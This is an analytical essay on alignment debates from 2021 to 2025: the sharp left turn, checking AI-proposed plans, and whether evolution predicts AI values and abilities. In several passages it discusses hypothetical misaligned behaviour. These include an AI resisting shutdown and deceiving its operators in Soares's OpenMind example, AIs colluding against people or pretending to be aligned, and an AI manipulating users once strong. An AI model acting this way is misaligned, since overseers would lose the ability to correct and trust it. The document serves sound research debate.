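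Christiano also expected AI to contribute to alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI doubled the speed of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He claimed that this weakened the argument that self-improvement quickly leads to disaster, not that it would solve the alignment problem.

Kosoy questioned whether AI would speed up alignment research as much as AI research, because success may be much easier to specify in AI research. If AI made AI research four times as fast and alignment research one and a half times as fast, five years of ordinary AI progress would take 15 months. Alignment researchers would do less than two years' worth of work in that time, instead of the five years' worth they would have done without the speedup.

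Help from AI is also less useful if people can't check it. In items 28–30, Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable of a pivotal act will know things people do not and that its plan will depend on that knowledge, so people cannot work out all the plan's consequences. He thought they could do so only if the AI were much weaker than humans at that kind of task.

Christiano replied that in almost every field of research, people can check a solution much more easily than they can find one. Kosoy agreed and thought Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge this, though she saw major difficulties in making such checks foolproof. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2018 that testing whether a program does its job is much easier than testing whether it also does something harmful. Christiano's examples from ordinary research also mostly involve designers who are not trying to fool the person checking.

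Christiano also suggested training AIs to find convincing objections to one another's proposals. Yudkowsky, in item 35, expected sufficiently intelligent AIs to cooperate against people instead. Christiano thought training could select for AIs that compete well, so people would not have to rely on the AIs' own incentives. Kosoy replied that an AI might compete properly until one critical moment and then persuade someone to release a dangerous system, and that correcting the AI through training afterwards would be too late.

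### What Yudkowsky answered

Yudkowsky never published a point-by-point reply to Christiano, but he responded to a comment about imitation. In item 32 he had argued that human words reveal only the surface of human thought, so an AI trained only on them probably cannot become powerful unless it develops an inner intelligence that works out how people think. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world.

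A reader suggested that Yudkowsky had meant only that imitation would not be safe. Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that people can certainly train powerful systems this way, but that in the limit they get a powerful optimizer that has figured out how to imitate humans.

Christiano answered that the timing matters. If imitation produces superhuman work before it produces a misaligned optimizer, people can use that work. He observed that language models of the time seemed to solve problems because they imitated people solving problems, not to imitate people as a means to some goal of their own. He asked Yudkowsky to predict when this would change.

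Yudkowsky gave no comparable answer to Christiano's points about combining small tasks and about MIRI's limited record. Soares came closer to answering the argument about continuous training that summer, when he described the sharp left turn.

Several of Christiano's disagreements were about Yudkowsky's confidence. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good points but drew much stronger conclusions than his arguments supported, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. Kosoy sympathized with this criticism, though she thought researchers on Christiano's side were often overconfident too. Shah still holds a similar view. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the arguments make catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that none gives a particularly compelling reason to expect it by default.

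Kosoy's review had grouped Yudkowsky with researchers who hope to solve alignment on paper before the problems appear in real systems. Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe people could solve it with a clever theory, or by adjusting weak, safe systems and hoping that their behaviour would carry over to stronger ones. He wanted humanity to "back off and augment", meaning that it should stop building such AI and first make people more intelligent. When Kosoy asked how the augmented people would solve alignment, Yudkowsky said that they could do it however they liked, and that any group still needing his hints should augment itself further.

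## Summer and autumn 2022: the sharp left turn

Christiano had answered Yudkowsky's list by saying that developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so its good behaviour never has to carry over all at once. Soares expected a sudden jump anyway. In *A central AI alignment problem*, published in June 2022, he predicted that some AI will begin to do well in areas far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will not spread along with its abilities. He called this the sharp left turn. Yudkowsky had told Shah much the same in November 2021, but Soares gave fuller reasons.

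### Why ability would spread and alignment would not

Soares began with a point he had made to Shah, that very different training tasks teach an AI the same useful ways of thinking. He argued that the same simple logic underlies all of them, just as the same arithmetic underlies every sum about bags of apples. He compared general ability to a well with wide, sloping sides, where an AI could start almost anywhere on the slope and would slide in with enough training.

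But a mind can use good thinking to pursue almost any goal. Soares called the goal a "free parameter". He saw nothing that would pull an AI towards its developers' intended goal as strongly as it would be pulled towards good thinking.

Soares also expected the slide to break whatever alignment the AI already had. An AI that plans well has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it usually can't achieve its goals once it is shut down. Its developers may have trained it to accept shutdown while it was too weak to act on that reason, but Soares thought such patches would fail once it was strong enough.

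He illustrated this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its developers train an AI in video games to pursue goals they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. They also train it not to engage in wishful thinking by convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. It answers moral questions correctly, and they conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help it reach any goal. But it starts trying to avoid shutdown, since accepting shutdown helps only its operators, and it deceives people if that helps.

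Soares argued for some of this and asserted the rest. He supported the claim that ability will spread abruptly with a comparison to human evolution, listed some objections, and then wrote that he was "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it." He gave reasons why alignment would fail to keep up, but accepted that they might not convince people. For example, he granted that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their training, and he left his answer to that for elsewhere.

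He also said in advance that if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, he would count this as hardly any evidence either way. He might change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence much better, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could only hope to recognize those levels when he saw them. A full superintelligence that had never taken such a turn would convince him, but he noted that this would come too late to change what he worked on. He named no earlier achievement that would clearly count against the hypothesis, which makes it hard to test in advance.

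Ngo asked in the comments why an AI would not become a superhuman scientist well before it learned to pursue goals coherently. He anticipated that Soares might answer that both abilities rest on the same structure, and compared this to an argument someone could have made before the industrial revolution. Since matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, they could have argued, people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making one kilogram of matter takes at least 25 billion kilowatt-hours. Similarly, an AI could become good at science long before it pursued goals coherently, even if both abilities share a structure. Soares did not estimate the gap between them in his argument.

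A later reviewer of Soares's post suggested how training itself might discard an AI's alignment. Early on, a network may be a loose collection of habits that roughly do what its developers want. A more coherent planner would score better, so training moves the network towards one. But the planner would store its goal in a different form, and planners with many different goals would score equally well, so training would not favour one that kept the old goal. The reviewer had not worked on the problem and offered this as an intuition. If it is right, smooth training could replace a patched system with a new one that lacks the patches.

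### The DeepMind team's separate claims

The AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, defines the turn in *Sharp Left Turn* without mentioning its speed, though many readers assume it is sudden. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (August 2022), Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong of DeepMind separated the ideas that people were combining under the name.

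| Claim | How it might come true |
|---|---|
| Abilities spread to many domains | The AI learns outside its training, for example by writing notes to itself |
| They spread suddenly (optional) | The AI gains one skill whose absence was holding back many others |
| Alignment methods that used to work stop working | The new abilities come from a source that the methods do not reach |
| People cannot intervene | They don't notice in time, or they notice but can't find a solution in time |

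The team suggested several ways an AI might learn outside training. An AI with a memory could accumulate knowledge until it passed some critical point. Even if developers restricted its memory, information could still return to it through its effects on the world. It might also read an explanation of step-by-step reasoning and then do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it had previously needed for a day's.

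A sudden change could happen if the AI came to understand its own situation. If it can already plan well when it learns that it is an AI in training, it can apply all of that ability to its training and its developers. The team compared this to prompting, in which a language model performs a new task after reading a few examples. The model's internal settings stay the same, so alignment methods that work by adjusting them have had no chance to take effect.

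These mechanisms challenge Christiano's answer more directly than Soares's analogy of the well does, because they let an AI improve between rounds of training. They are also fairly realistic, since AI agents built from language models now keep notes. But notes in plain language are easier to inspect than a network's internal settings, and developers can shorten the time between rounds.

Krakovna later wrote that the sharp left turn is a special case of the danger her team worries about most. That danger arises if an AI's abilities generalize widely, alignment methods fail, and people do not intervene. The change need not be sudden, and the methods need not be fundamentally unsuited to the new system. Someone can therefore reject much of Soares's account and still expect a catastrophe.

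### Whether an aligned AI could protect its own goals

In November Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Shah published a second part about how alignment methods might fail. They examined what they considered the most promising plan, in which developers find a model with good goals before the turn and the model then protects those goals itself. An AI that wants people to flourish has a reason to make sure its future self does too. The plan could therefore succeed even if the developers' tools for reading the AI's thoughts stopped working partway through the turn.

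It depends on several conditions:

- The model acquires good goals before it understands that it is in training. If it understands this while its goals are bad, it may pretend to be aligned.
- It can think about how its goals might change before it becomes generally good at planning.
- It notices small changes in its goals and foresees which new ways of thinking would alter them.
- It understands what people want well enough to preserve that, and not just a rough substitute.

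The team thought the second condition was plausible because many people can predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers, even if they are not good planners in general. A model that foresaw such a change in itself might choose to avoid the turn. The first condition is harder for developers to meet. The team proposed that developers restart the search whenever they detected bad goals or early signs of deception, but deceptive models may far outnumber aligned ones, and the tools for telling them apart were still crude.

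One commenter thought the plan missed the main danger, which is that the AI keeps its old goals and those goals no longer lead to what people want. For example, a model whose goal is high user ratings might help users while it is weak and manipulate them once it is strong, without its goal ever changing. Krakovna replied that she counted this as part of preserving goals, and that an AI sufficiently committed to being helpful would ask people how to apply its goals in unfamiliar situations.

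Her reply is reasonable for an AI that already has the right goal, but it means developers must do nearly all the alignment work before the turn. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* distinguishes giving an AI the right goal from aligning only its behaviour. Forcing a child to follow a rule does not necessarily make the child adopt the values behind it. Similarly, an AI with only good behaviour might still kill everyone after the turn. Developers would need to know which kind of AI they had built before the turn, when both kinds would pass the same tests.

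### Seeing a turn in advance

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, two alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that developers might get some warning. They looked at seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which accuracy stayed low as models grew and then rose sharply. Even while accuracy was low, larger models gave steadily higher probability to the correct answers. Perez and Nanda suggested tracking deception and power-seeking in the same way, so that researchers could see these behaviours becoming more likely before any model displayed them.

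Christiano explained in the comments why a smooth improvement can look abrupt. Suppose a ten-word answer counts as correct only if every word is right. A model that gives each correct word a probability of 0.5 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. The logarithm of the probability per word, the kind of score Perez and Nanda used, rises from −0.69 to −0.22 to −0.05. Most of the improvement in that score therefore comes before most of the improvement in accuracy.

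Other commenters doubted that this amounts to prediction. One objected that Perez and Nanda had started with tasks on which they already knew accuracy would jump. Tasks on which models never improved might show the same smooth rise in probability, in which case researchers could not use the rise to predict improvement. Another pointed to multiple-choice results in which right and wrong answers both became more probable as models grew. The two probabilities diverged only once training used slightly more than 10²² calculations.

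Test results also depend on how researchers ask the question. On one logic task, models of every size seemed to be guessing. When researchers prompted them to reason step by step, accuracy rose with model size, from about 45% to nearly 100%. A test that shows no improvement with size can therefore miss an ability that a different prompt would reveal.

Perez and Nanda clarified that they hoped to predict whether a dangerous behaviour would appear, but not when. Nanda still expected abrupt changes inside networks to matter a great deal. Their method helps counter the optional claim that abilities spread without warning, if researchers know which behaviours to measure. It helps less with an AI that has learned to recognize tests, and it does not tell developers how to keep an AI aligned once they see the change coming.

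### The "hard bits" and the researchers' answers

In July 2022, Soares published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, in which he went through the plans he knew of and asked how each would keep an AI aligned through the sharp left turn. He wrote most of the discussion as imaginary conversations and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of the researchers. He was pessimistic mainly because he thought almost nobody was working on the central part of alignment. He did not think the problem was unusually difficult by scientific standards.

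By his count, about three lines of research supported by MIRI addressed part of the problem, and perhaps one or two others could help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it.

One of the nine was Truthful AI, a proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others to build AI systems that tell the truth. If it worked, people could ask an AI whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares replied that nobody knows how to make an AI keep any chosen goal through the turn, even one as simple as filling the universe with diamonds. Telling the truth is a harder goal because it depends on what the AI's listeners understand and on which omissions count as misleading.

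Cotton-Barratt answered that the proposal was never meant to solve the hard part. He hoped it would better prepare society to deal with AI and attract talented people to a related problem. He added that he could not yet see the hard part clearly and feared that working on it too early would lead him to miss the point. Soares's criticism therefore applies to what Truthful AI leaves unsolved, but it is a weak objection to the paper's aims.

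Soares also criticized ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC wanted to train a "reporter" alongside an AI to reveal what the AI knows, so that developers could discover a harmful plan and train against it. Soares objected that the AI might gain its new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, so more training might not correct it quickly. The AI might also invent concepts that the reporter could not interpret. A reporter that kept up with the AI would have become highly capable too, and people would then need a way to keep it honest.

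Christiano replied that this was too vague to help. ARC was already studying specific ways in which an AI's abilities might extend beyond its training. The AI might have a model of cause and effect that stays accurate in new conditions, reason through longer chains of logic, or learn by trial and error after its release. In each case, ARC asked whether the reporter's abilities would extend as far as the AI's. Some cases raised real problems, but Christiano had found none that ruled out the approach, and he asked Soares to describe one that did. Another researcher on the project said ELK was not intended to solve the sharp left turn.

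Wentworth objected that stating a problem concretely can be the hardest part of solving it, so researchers who work only on problems they can already state may never reach the one that matters. Christiano answered that he needed only an example of how a particular approach would fail, not a formal statement. To him, concrete failures such as deception already seemed to explain why existing proposals would not work, and he did not see a further pattern of failures that only the sharp left turn could explain. Soares could be right even if he cannot produce an example, but ARC has nothing specific to fix until somebody does.

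Soares imagined Ngo and Shah proposing to train an AI with some awareness of the risks and "hope for the best." Shah said his actual plan was to give people as much power as possible to detect problems in an AI's behavior and reasoning. He agreed that this barely addressed the sharp left turn, and said he did not focus on the turn because he considered it unlikely. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. He said he understood why Soares was worried but not why Soares was so confident.

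Shah then said he thought the crux was how many structures general ability can have. He read Soares as believing that there is roughly one natural structure, which almost any sufficiently capable AI will end up with. If there are many, and the dangerous one is just the result of careless training, then better oversight could lead to a different one. Soares assumes there is roughly one when he pictures a single well, and his comparison with arithmetic illustrates that assumption but isn't evidence for it.

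### The case that alignment generalizes further

Other critics, including the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge, argue against Soares that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Most people can tell whether a patient has recovered, but few can cure the disease. Similarly, on this view, an AI trained on a great deal of human writing will be able to recognize that people object to drastic outcomes, such as a poisoned water supply, years before it can cause them.

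Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, had made a related claim in a 2022 comment on Soares's post. He agreed that corrigibility generalizes badly, but thought that ordinary values generalize reasonably well and that ways of weighing values against each other generalize very well. He argued that different parts of a trained network come to value different things because they specialize in different situations. To act as a whole, the network has to resolve conflicts between these values, for instance by looking for cases where a proposed compromise would badly violate one of them. Pope noted that moral philosophers test theories in much the same way, and he suspected that systems tend towards this process more strongly than towards general ability.

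If he is right, there is a second well, which affects the AI's goals. But a fair compromise among a network's parts depends on what those parts value. A network whose parts value high ratings, finished tasks and human welfare would reach a different compromise from one whose parts value only high ratings and finished tasks, no matter how good their reasoning.

The argument about judging has a similar gap. Soares can accept that an AI will judge outcomes as people would, since he expected AIs to give good answers to moral questions before the turn. He doubts that these judgements will control what the AI does. In some designs they could. Kosoy pointed out that an AI can learn a model of the world and a measure of what is good separately, then use both to choose its plans, so that it applies the same measure to any new plan it thinks of. Kosoy expected alignment to generalize better in this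 design than it did under natural selection, but not nearly well enough, partly because the examples people provide may contain systematic errors.

A stronger planner also needs better judgement. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful but looks excellent to the AI. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of coming across one of these. An AI with the same judgement that considers 10,000 is almost certain to, and it will choose the harmful plan if it looks better than all the good ones. The AI's judgement might improve along with its planning, as Christiano hoped a reward could, and the outcome then depends on which improves faster. Judging plans is easier than making them, which favours the optimists but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

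Steven Byrnes reviews both theses in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He uses the term for the point at which AIs become able to keep learning on their own without limit, as humanity did when it went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. He says this change has not yet started. One reader was optimistic because developers can study each generation of models and add whatever its training lacked. Byrnes restated this, uncharitably by his own account, as the argument that no turn will happen because none has happened yet. If Byrnes is right about what the turn is, the good judgement of today's models is limited evidence about it, because those models learned mostly from material and feedback that people chose for them.

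## 2021 to 2025: evolution as evidence about the values that training installs

Natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced a general intelligence. People on both sides of the dispute over the sharp left turn therefore asked what it had done to human values. Yudkowsky and Soares drew an argument from it that runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness and nothing else.
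2. Humans do not pursue fitness as such, even now that they know what it is.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the ways that led to this.
4. Therefore, an AI will not end up pursuing the goal its developers train it on.

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, including through relatives. A person shares half of their genes with a child and a quarter with a niece or nephew, so helping a sister raise two extra children counts as much as having one extra child.

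Early humans knew nothing about genetic fitness and did not need to, because those who liked sex tended to have children, and those who liked sweet and fatty food tended to get enough energy to survive. These desires were proxies for fitness because satisfying them usually raised it in the conditions of the time. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and ice cream supplies sugar and fat to people who already eat too much of both. A man who cared only about fitness would pay a great deal to become a sperm donor, but few men do, even after learning genetics.

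In his list of lethalities, which MIRI later republished, Yudkowsky explained why training might correct beliefs more reliably than goals. Someone who wrongly believes that a berry is safe to eat gets ill, but someone who wants sex and not descendants suffers no penalty as long as sex leads to descendants. Yudkowsky thought this was true of gradient descent as well as natural selection.

### Whether our ancestors could have wanted fitness

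The earliest objection came up in Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion of obedience on 5 September 2021. Ngo had compared its likely strength to that of the survival instinct, and Yudkowsky asked whether he meant the instinct to explicitly maximize fitness, which humans do not have. Ngo replied that our ancestors could not understand genetic fitness or how to achieve it, so it made sense that evolution had not made them pursue it directly. An AI that learns from human writing, by contrast, can learn what obedience is.

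Yudkowsky still expected training to produce only correlates of its target, though he admitted that gradient descent works very differently from a search over genes.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation when he and Alexander discussed how people come to have morals. A mutation can fairly easily make an animal dislike rotten food, but it is much harder for mutations to produce one that wants to maximize its fitness and is born knowing that rotten food will leave it with fewer offspring. Yudkowsky estimated that only about 7.5 megabytes of the human genome describe how to wire a brain with 100 trillion connections, or one bit for every 1.7 million connections. The genome therefore has to rely on simple instincts and leave the rest to learning.

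Pope made Ngo's objection more precise. Selection can favour a trait only if some members of a species have more of it than others. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none valued it, and selection could not favour that value. Pope repeated this explanation in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), his reply to a podcast interview. Turner made a similar point about learning. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness cannot learn to value it.

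One commenter replied that our ancestors did know what grandchildren were. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness far better than wanting sex or sweet food, yet humans did not evolve to plan their lives around that goal, so a missing concept can't be the whole explanation.

The size of the genome may explain some of the rest. Genes can build a tongue that detects sugar, but they have no obvious way to locate the concept of a grandchild in a brain that learns it years after birth. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network, including whatever part represents obedience. Training could therefore connect an AI's goals to the concept of obedience, as evolution could hardly have done with grandchildren, though this doesn't show that it will.

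### Animal breeding

Christiano thought natural selection was a weak analogy, mainly because people can shape an AI's training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he suggested animal breeding as a better one. A breeder decides which traits matter, sees how each generation turns out, and can choose differently if something goes wrong. Christiano guessed that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the range of things humans now do. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until their descendants were far more capable than humans are now.

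Christiano called the lesson of breeding "much more tentative" than the one Yudkowsky drew from natural selection, but he still thought the programme might eventually fail. Breeding also shares a problem with patches. A breeder who gets rid of every dog seen biting someone will favour gentle dogs, but also dogs that bite only when nobody is looking. Dogs are not very good at this kind of concealment, but a capable AI might be.

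Yudkowsky had tried to answer such objections in advance. He predicted that readers would point out differences between gradient descent and evolution, such as how little information passes through the genome. He complained that these readers gave far more weight to cases in which optimization had not produced a general intelligence than to the one case in which it had. This complaint applies to breeding, because breeders have only modified animals that natural selection had already made. But being the only such case does not by itself make evolution a good guide to AI.

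Byrnes later partly accommodated the critics by replacing natural selection with a deliberate designer, a hypothetical minor goddess called Ev. She designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them pain so they will avoid injury, a taste for sugar so they will eat well, and a liking for new places so they will explore. She tests them in Africa, makes adjustments and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking hormonal contraceptives and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games at home.

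In Byrnes's story, Ev chose sensible rewards and her tests went well. She was surprised because people invented things that neither she nor her tests had anticipated. Byrnes accepted that developers can supervise an AI much more closely than Ev supervised humanity. His story therefore weakens the hope that careful design will be enough, but not Christiano's hope that people will keep correcting the AI as it changes.

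### How values form within a lifetime

Pope and Turner also objected that Yudkowsky had compared AI training with the wrong process. Evolution shapes values only indirectly, through genes that build a brain with certain rewards and ways of learning. The person's values then form over a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts the connections in a single network, which is more like one brain learning. In 2022 Pope therefore argued that researchers should compare people's values with what those people have found rewarding, not with genetic fitness.

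He added that there is much more evidence of this kind, because the human species evolved only once, while billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains in different surroundings, and researchers can still study them. In his thinking about AI values, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%. He later shifted a good deal of weight to machine learning experiments.

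Pope thought people's values usually have a lot in common with their rewarding experiences. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably does not want a future without dogs, and would be unlikely to wipe them out after becoming very powerful. He didn't claim that people pursue reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them as much pleasure as possible but killed someone in their family. Pope's comparison supports the part of Yudkowsky's conclusion that says a learner does not end up pursuing the quantity that trained it. But it gives developers more hope of predicting what the learner will value.

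Pope used ice cream to show the difference. A person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and wants more, which he considered a normal effect of reward. Modern people have new brains, which learned in a world that already contained ice cream. Nobody learned to hunt gazelles on the savannah and then behaved strangely when they first encountered ice cream. Pope concluded that the example provides little evidence about an AI that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.

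One critic replied that an AI also learns on two timescales. A language model trains for a long period, like a species' evolutionary history, and then interprets the text a user gives it, somewhat as a person learns from new experiences. The critic also noted that developers want useful answers and conversations but train language models to predict text because this is easy to score. The critic accepted that liking ice cream is a case of rewarding the wrong thing, but expected AI developers to make the same mistake. That is plausible, though it supports Yudkowsky's separate worry about flawed ratings more than his claim that an AI will fail to adopt even a perfect target.

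Comparing AI training to childhood can also obscure how much evolution contributes to a child's morals. Alexander asked why an AI that developers punish for stealing would not learn that stealing is wrong, as most children do. Yudkowsky compared children to animals that grow thick fur in cold weather. The cold triggers the fur, but only in a species that already has the genes for it. He thought punishment and kindness similarly assemble a child's morals from parts that humans are born with. An AI would lack those parts, so similar treatment might produce something quite different. Alexander himself had mentioned sociopaths, who learn from punishment only that they should avoid getting caught.

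In another discussion, someone defending Pope's view pointed out that people who are born blind still develop ordinary human values. They lack all the rewards that depend on sight, and their brains use the visual areas for other purposes. Humans probably did not evolve a separate adaptation for blindness, so human values seem able to survive some large changes in the brain. But blind people still have most other human rewards, including those that come from touch and company, so the example is weak evidence about a system that starts with none of them.

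The small size of the genome gives Yudkowsky a reason to doubt that gradient descent will reproduce human kindness, which developed from a few simple instincts under unusual conditions. It also gives his critics a reason to doubt that gradient descent will repeat evolution's failure.

### Whether humans are a success for evolution

Some people rejected the premise that humans turned out badly by evolution's standard. Many told Soares that humans do care about having children, which seems close to caring about fitness. He replied in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that humans regularly give up some fitness for other things they value, a claim he hoped everyone could agree on. He also made the more controversial claim that the future would be bad if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness.

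For the modest claim, Soares imagined someone offering to replace his enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The person would also make him attractive enough to potential mates to offset any disadvantage. Soares would refuse, though something that cared only about fitness would accept. He also expected that parents would still love their children if the children moved into computers and no longer had genomes, which suggests that parents love the children and not the copies of their genes.

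A commenter said that evolutionary psychologists had held much the same view for decades. Since the late 1980s they have described humans as carrying out many specific adaptations, such as those concerning food, mates and relatives, rather than trying to maximize fitness.

Soares supported the stronger claim by arguing that two goals that are similar in ordinary conditions can lead to very different results when something pursues one of them to an extreme. A powerful AI might find ways to satisfy its own desires without producing anything that people would enjoy, much as people use condoms to have sex without reproducing. This explains how a small mismatch could become a disaster, but it does not show how large the mismatch would be.

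Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (October 2023) that evolution's record is encouraging. He measured success by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimated that humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape. He thought it didn't matter whether individual people pursue fitness, because a species can succeed even if many of its members don't. He added that if intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, we might expect to find traces of earlier ones, such as the ruins of cities built by ancestors of the elephant.

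The missing ruins are weak evidence, because they could also mean that intelligence rarely evolves. Cannell also noted that if our ancestors had stopped reproducing, nobody would be here to discuss it. We would therefore observe a surviving human species whether such failures were rare or common.

Cannell's critics objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large numbers as such. For example, a gene whose carriers always have 10% more offspring than their neighbours will spread through the whole species, even if it lowers everybody's fertility as it spreads and the species then dies out. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans look successful by any reasonable measure.

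They continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where his opponent repeated that people often know how to spread their genes and choose not to. One commenter gave the world average as 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and expected groups that have more children to replace those that have fewer. Another replied that culture and technology now change too fast for selection to keep up.

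Cannell also hoped that humans would eventually move beyond biology. If they replaced their DNA with something better or copied their minds into computers, this might be a triumph or a complete failure by his measure, depending on whether it requires genes made of DNA. We cannot tell from human history which measure is right, because all have given the same result so far. Developers could face a similar problem if their training examples fit several different goals.

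Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, went further than Cannell and suggested that natural selection favours whatever continues to exist. By that standard, humans could do extremely well by settling other galaxies. Several readers replied that survival and expansion help with almost any goal. An AI with terrible goals would want to survive and spread too, so humanity's success at surviving and spreading is poor evidence that an AI would want what its developers intended.

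Kaj Sotala instead challenged the premise that evolution had a single target. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he argued that fitness describes how strongly selection favours a trait, while the traits it favours can change. For example, bacteria may benefit from producing a toxin in some conditions and from not producing it in others. Developers can train an AI on one consistent goal, so he thought it should be much more likely to do what they selected it for.

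A reader answered that selection can also favour a combined trait, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. Limits on complexity often prevent a species from having both responses. The reader expected training to be limited in the same way and to produce the simplest goal that fits the examples, even if the developers' target never changes. Sotala's objection is still fair against the claim that evolution consistently selected for one thing, but the argument about AI does not depend on that claim.

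### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares again pointed out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that natural selection favoured fitness and produced people who love ice cream and use condoms. They predicted that current methods would likewise give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores during training. They also expected the result to be alien to us, which is a stronger claim than saying that training might miss its target.

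One reader thought the book had overlooked the objection about concepts. Humans are born knowing very little, and took roughly 200,000 years to discover what genetic fitness is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the same objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argued that an AI will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its development, so these concepts are more likely to shape what it wants. He accepted that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. He was unsure whether an AI built with current methods would have alien drives, and did not claim that it would be safe.

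Carlsmith's objection is much the same as Ngo's in 2021, but part of it now has better evidence. Ngo was talking about future systems, while the language models of 2025 could already discuss honesty in detail. It is harder to tell how much concepts like honesty control what the models do, and the history of human evolution can't show that.

### What a single case can show

A commenter on Cannell's essay made a useful list of claims that people often conflate, and thought everyone could agree on the first two in the table below.

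| Claim about an AI and its training target | What human evolution shows |
|---|---|
| It need not want the target | True, because most people do not want to maximize fitness |
| It cannot want the target | False, because somebody somewhere probably does want to |
| It will probably fail disastrously without special precautions | Unclear, because one case does not give a failure rate |
| Wanting something close to the target is good enough | Unclear, because it depends on what options the AI has |

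On the third claim, the commenter guessed that Soares would put the chance of failure at 90% or a little more. The commenter's own estimate was about 50% for the kind of AI they expected people to build, and they refused to give a number for training in general. They didn't think evolution was similar enough to AI training to help with the estimate.

Even if evolution and gradient descent were alike, a single failure would not justify near certainty of another. Someone who starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then sees one failure in one trial, should expect the next trial to fail with probability (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. That would be a serious risk when failure could kill everyone. But the differences between the two processes weaken this evidence, and Yudkowsky has to rely on his theoretical reasons to be much more confident.

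Sotala drew a similar distinction in the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He accepted a weak version of the argument, that an AI's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejected a strong version, that human history shows it will drift catastrophically by default.

A defender of the analogy thought the weak version was worrying enough. Some human drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, do not prescribe any particular action. They led people to eradicate smallpox, which nobody could attempt for most of human history. An AI's drives might similarly stay the same but lead to completely new behaviour once it had new abilities. Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood why anyone wanted to destroy a disease, even if not how. He thought human values had remained recognizable, which counts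 against the strong version. But an AI could still do great harm through drives that its developers recognized.

Yudkowsky also accepted that training does not always fail in this way. He told Alexander that developers could probably train a narrow AI to collect achievements in *Minecraft* without much trouble. If they trained it in the same environment where they used it, any harmful difference between its goal and its score would show up, and further training could remove it. He compared this to humans living as hunter-gatherers for a million years instead of fifty thousand. He thought it might even work for an AI with general abilities up to human level, if the environment were safe and the score captured everything the developers wanted. He is pessimistic because he believes that no task able to save the world meets those conditions. On this view, how far an AI's goals drift would depend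 partly on how different its work is from its training, and experimenters can vary that difference in the laboratory.

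## 2021 to 2025: evolution as evidence for a sudden jump in ability

People on both sides also argued about what human evolution implies for AI's abilities, as distinct from its values. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and work in much the same way, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. If a modest change to a brain can add so much ability, a modest change to an AI might too, and its abilities could then outgrow its safeguards. Developers can triple or quadruple the computing power they use in training fairly quickly, so people often cite the comparison as evidence for a fast takeoff.

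### Chimpanzees in the 2021 logs

Christiano had argued against the comparison in the 2018 essay that he and Yudkowsky discussed in September 2021, saying that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never selected for that ability. The traits a process selects for can improve steadily while other abilities change abruptly. A few simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at science or building up a culture, but those abilities had little to do with their daily lives. AI companies do select for usefulness, so Christiano expected them to find such changes early and usefulness to rise more smoothly. Ngo named this the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, where he regretted that so few people had engaged with it.

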